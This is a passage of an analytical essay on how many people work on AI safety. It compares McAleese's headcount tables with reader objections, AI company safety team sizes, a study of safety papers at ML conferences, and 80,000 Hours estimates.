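Plaut could vouch for this in his own area, academic technical research, and expected it to hold in other sectors too. He also thought the technical list was missing many Chinese groups, including some that openly call their work AI safety. He gave the example of a Beijing group whose web address contains "AI safety and superalignment". He added that US university initiatives on "responsible AI", such as one at Carnegie Mellon, might count, depending on the definition.

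McAleese's 2022 definition covers a Beijing laboratory that works on alignment, so leaving it out of the count is an omission. Responsible AI often means work on fairness and bias, which the definition excludes. A complete list might therefore add most of the missing Chinese alignment researchers but few of the responsible AI initiatives.

Sixteen of the 67 active technical organizations McAleese lists are university groups, with a total of 131 FTEs, more than a fifth of the technical total. Most are the research groups of individual professors, such as Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT and Sharon Li at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. It's hard to know when such a list is complete, because any computer science department could have another professor who belongs on it. The only recognizably Chinese entry in the technical table is Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 people.

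McAleese agreed with Plaut that he was using the number of people at AI safety organizations as a proxy for the size of the field. He gave a researcher who splits their time between safety and other work as an example of someone this could miss. Plaut replied that he also meant people who work more or less entirely on AI safety but don't describe themselves that way or belong to a safety organization. Leaving them out is a more serious problem for the count, because they meet McAleese's full-time rule and researchers who split their time don't. McAleese said he might add an "other" category, which his 2022 tables had and his 2025 tables lacked.

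Other readers made similar points. One thought dozens of organizations that did at least some AI safety work were missing, and McAleese replied that he had never come across the ones the reader listed and would work on including them. Another said that social scientists now had a "gigantic literature" on governing AI to prevent existential risks. None of them estimated how many people were missing. The only figure came from a commenter who had inferred a 50 to 100% undercount from McAleese's upward revisions.

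Some errors go in the other direction. The commenter who thought that perhaps a quarter of the Leverhulme Centre's 25 FTEs were relevant was a staff member called Sean. He was counting a group called AI:FAR and a large part of the Kinds of Intelligence programme, which mainly evaluates AI systems and advises policymakers based on the results.

If the same fraction applied at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, the combined total for the three would fall from 55 to about 14, lowering the non-technical count by about 8%. Plaut also noted that not everyone at a safety organization works on safety, but he expected the undercount to be larger. He is probably right, since adding just five more university groups of ten people each would offset this correction.

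### Safety staff at the AI companies

The 2025 technical table lists 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, which together make up 14% of the technical total. A reader on LessWrong was surprised that the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so small.

McAleese had counted only full-time safety and interpretability teams, judging their size partly from publications. He thought he might be underestimating these teams because the companies had been growing quickly. He also thought the companies might have many employees who sometimes worked on safety, and that together they would add a lot to the true number of full-time equivalents. Another commenter thought that Google DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people.

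Estimating staff from publications is particularly difficult for these companies because they publish at different rates, and a safety team at a company that publishes little will look smaller than it is. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, an analysis of the three companies' publications, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog for 2016 to 2025, 86 from Anthropic's for 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, whose index went back only to 2023.

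The non-technical table has another inconsistency. Sean asked why it included Google DeepMind but not other frontier companies with safety or governance teams, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. McAleese promised to add more of them. The printed table now has 10 people each for DeepMind and OpenAI, but neither of the other two companies. (The total in his summary covers four more organizations and 11 more people than the table, so he may have added some there.)

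Even large errors in the company counts would change the total only moderately. If Google DeepMind has 40 safety researchers rather than 30, the technical count rises by less than 2%. If McAleese missed half of the technical safety staff at all three companies, it rises by 14%, to about 690.

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) wrote that the people at AI companies who focus on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight, which suggests a few hundred at most. McAleese's figures for the three companies total 105, including non-technical staff, so the true number could be two or three times his without contradicting her.

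Olson argued more broadly that spending on safety roles looks like "a rounding error" next to spending on more powerful systems. McAleese's numbers fit that description. He listed 25 people at OpenAI, counting both kinds of work, which was less than 1% of the company's roughly 3,000 employees in March 2025. But many of the other employees don't do research, so comparing against the whole staff makes the safety share look smaller.

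Comparing safety researchers only with frontier AI researchers gives a smaller ratio. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a chapter of its career guide, estimates that probably fewer than 10,000 people do research on frontier AI. That is at most about 17 for each of the 600 technical safety researchers in McAleese's estimate. The forum post that used a figure of 100,000 machine-learning researchers put the ratio at about 300 to 1.

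### Safety papers at machine-learning conferences

Counting papers does not require finding organizations first. A 2026 study did this for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the main machine-learning conferences. It used an AI model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers that the conferences had accepted since 2019. The model sorted the papers into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class.

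| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

From 2022 to 2025, the number of safety papers grew about fifteenfold, while McAleese's technical headcount doubled. Some of the difference is because the conferences grew about 2.5-fold, and the rest is because the share of papers about safety rose sixfold.

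The authors then searched the first page and acknowledgements of each safety paper for names from a list of known safety organizations, training programmes and funders, and had an AI model verify the matches. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to at least one name on the list. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers whose full text they could retrieve did, or 16%. The authors thought they had missed about 10% of the affiliations, but the share would still be below 20% after correcting for that.

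This is good evidence for Plaut's objection. The safety organizations publish more each year, but most of the growth comes from researchers with no visible connection to them. McAleese looked for AI safety organizations, so he would have trouble finding these people. However, he counted some university groups that might publish without naming a safety organization or funder, so a paper with no visible link could still come from someone in his tables.

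The papers are a poor basis for a headcount, because the study didn't measure how much time they took, and many of the people who wrote them probably spend most of their time on other research. The 804 safety papers from 2026 without a detected link would represent about 200 FTEs if the average paper took three months of one person's full-time work, and about 800 if it took a year.

A paper's topic also doesn't show whether its authors meant to reduce existential risk, which McAleese's definition requires. The safety class includes 298 papers on adversarial robustness (making models withstand inputs designed to fool them), which is also useful for ordinary products. The study's authors wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but found that AI models judged it poorly and that even people could disagree.

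Conference papers are also a poor measure of safety organizations' work, much of which appears in preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts that the study doesn't cover. In eight years of papers, the study found only nine on AI control, meaning safeguards to prevent a disaster even if a system has the wrong goals. Redwood Research, which McAleese lists under AI control, has 10 FTEs in his 2025 table.

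### Estimates from 80,000 Hours

Hilton tried to account for academics in 2022. On 19 December that year, about three months after McAleese's first post, he raised the estimate in his 80,000 Hours profile from 300 people to 400. He said this reflected a better method, not a notable change in the number of researchers.

He made three estimates and combined them. The first came from AI Watch, the database behind his earlier figure. For the second, he adapted a method by Gavin Leech that includes a proportion of academic computer science, and added an estimate of relevant academic work in other subjects. The third used McAleese's 2022 tables, with small changes to how they categorized the organizations.

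| Method | Technical FTEs (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTEs (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| Leech's method | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| McAleese's tables | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |
| Geometric mean | about 312 | about 107 |

The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product, so a single very high estimate affects it less than it would an ordinary average. Hilton's results add up to about 419, which he rounded to 400, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000.

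This is not fully independent confirmation of McAleese's own total of 400, because a third of the evidence is his data. Without his tables, the geometric means of the other two methods add up to about 460, which is still fairly close. But AI Watch gives a total of 347 and Leech's method gives 680, so the agreement with McAleese appears only when the two are averaged.

The technical estimates are more informative on their own. The method that tries to include academics gives more than twice as many technical researchers as McAleese's tables do. We would expect this if Plaut's objection is right, and it suggests that McAleese's first count may have had the same gap as his second. But that method's interval runs from 125 to 1,848, which is consistent with nearly any view of the number.

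Hilton also estimated that about 800 people worked in complementary roles, such as support staff. He calculated this from the ratio of researchers to total staff at organizations in AI Watch. The estimate is even less certain, with a 90% interval of 2 to 2,357. He spent about two days on the whole exercise and doubted that more work would change anyone's decisions.

80,000 Hours' more recent figures are higher. Its 2026 article *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* cites "a 2025 analysis" that found 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI. That analysis is McAleese's. The EA Forum lists the article among the posts that link to his, and the career guide attributes the same total to him. 80,000 Hours thinks 1,100 might be an undercount because the count includes only organizations that explicitly call their work AI safety. It estimates that a few thousand people focus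 on the most important risks from advanced AI.

The reason the article gives is only partly accurate. McAleese told a commenter that he included organizations that focused on safety or contributed significantly to it, and his tables contain several, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, that don't present themselves as AI safety organizations. A broader definition could also explain some of the gap between 1,100 and a few thousand. The article's list of worrying challenges includes small groups using AI to seize power, conflict between great powers, and how to treat AI systems whose welfare might matter. The article doesn't explain how 80,000 Hours reached its estimate.

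The article uses the number to argue that the field is still neglected, and a few thousand people is few enough to support that argument. For comparison, the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and the World Health Organization has more than 8,000.

The career guide gives a separate, lower figure of "probably around 1,000" people doing research on AI alignment and control. The note supporting it cites McAleese's 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers, so it isn't an independent estimate. The 500 include campaigners and the staff of the European AI Office, who aren't doing alignment research, so his tables support a figure nearer to 600.

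When a reader of his newsletter asked how many people were working on each kind of AI risk, Todd said he was "pretty confident" that the number for misalignment alone was in the thousands and not the tens of thousands. He based this on his knowledge of the organizations in the field, so it is an informed impression rather than a count. It is more useful as an upper limit than as evidence that McAleese's total should be several times higher.

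Todd's answer is hard to reconcile with the career guide. He presumably wrote the guide too, since its author calls William MacAskill his co-founder. He may have been including policy and support staff, while the guide refers only to researchers. Todd added that many of the other major risks get less attention than misalignment. The 80,000 Hours guide estimates that only tens of people work directly on one of them, the use of AI to concentrate power.
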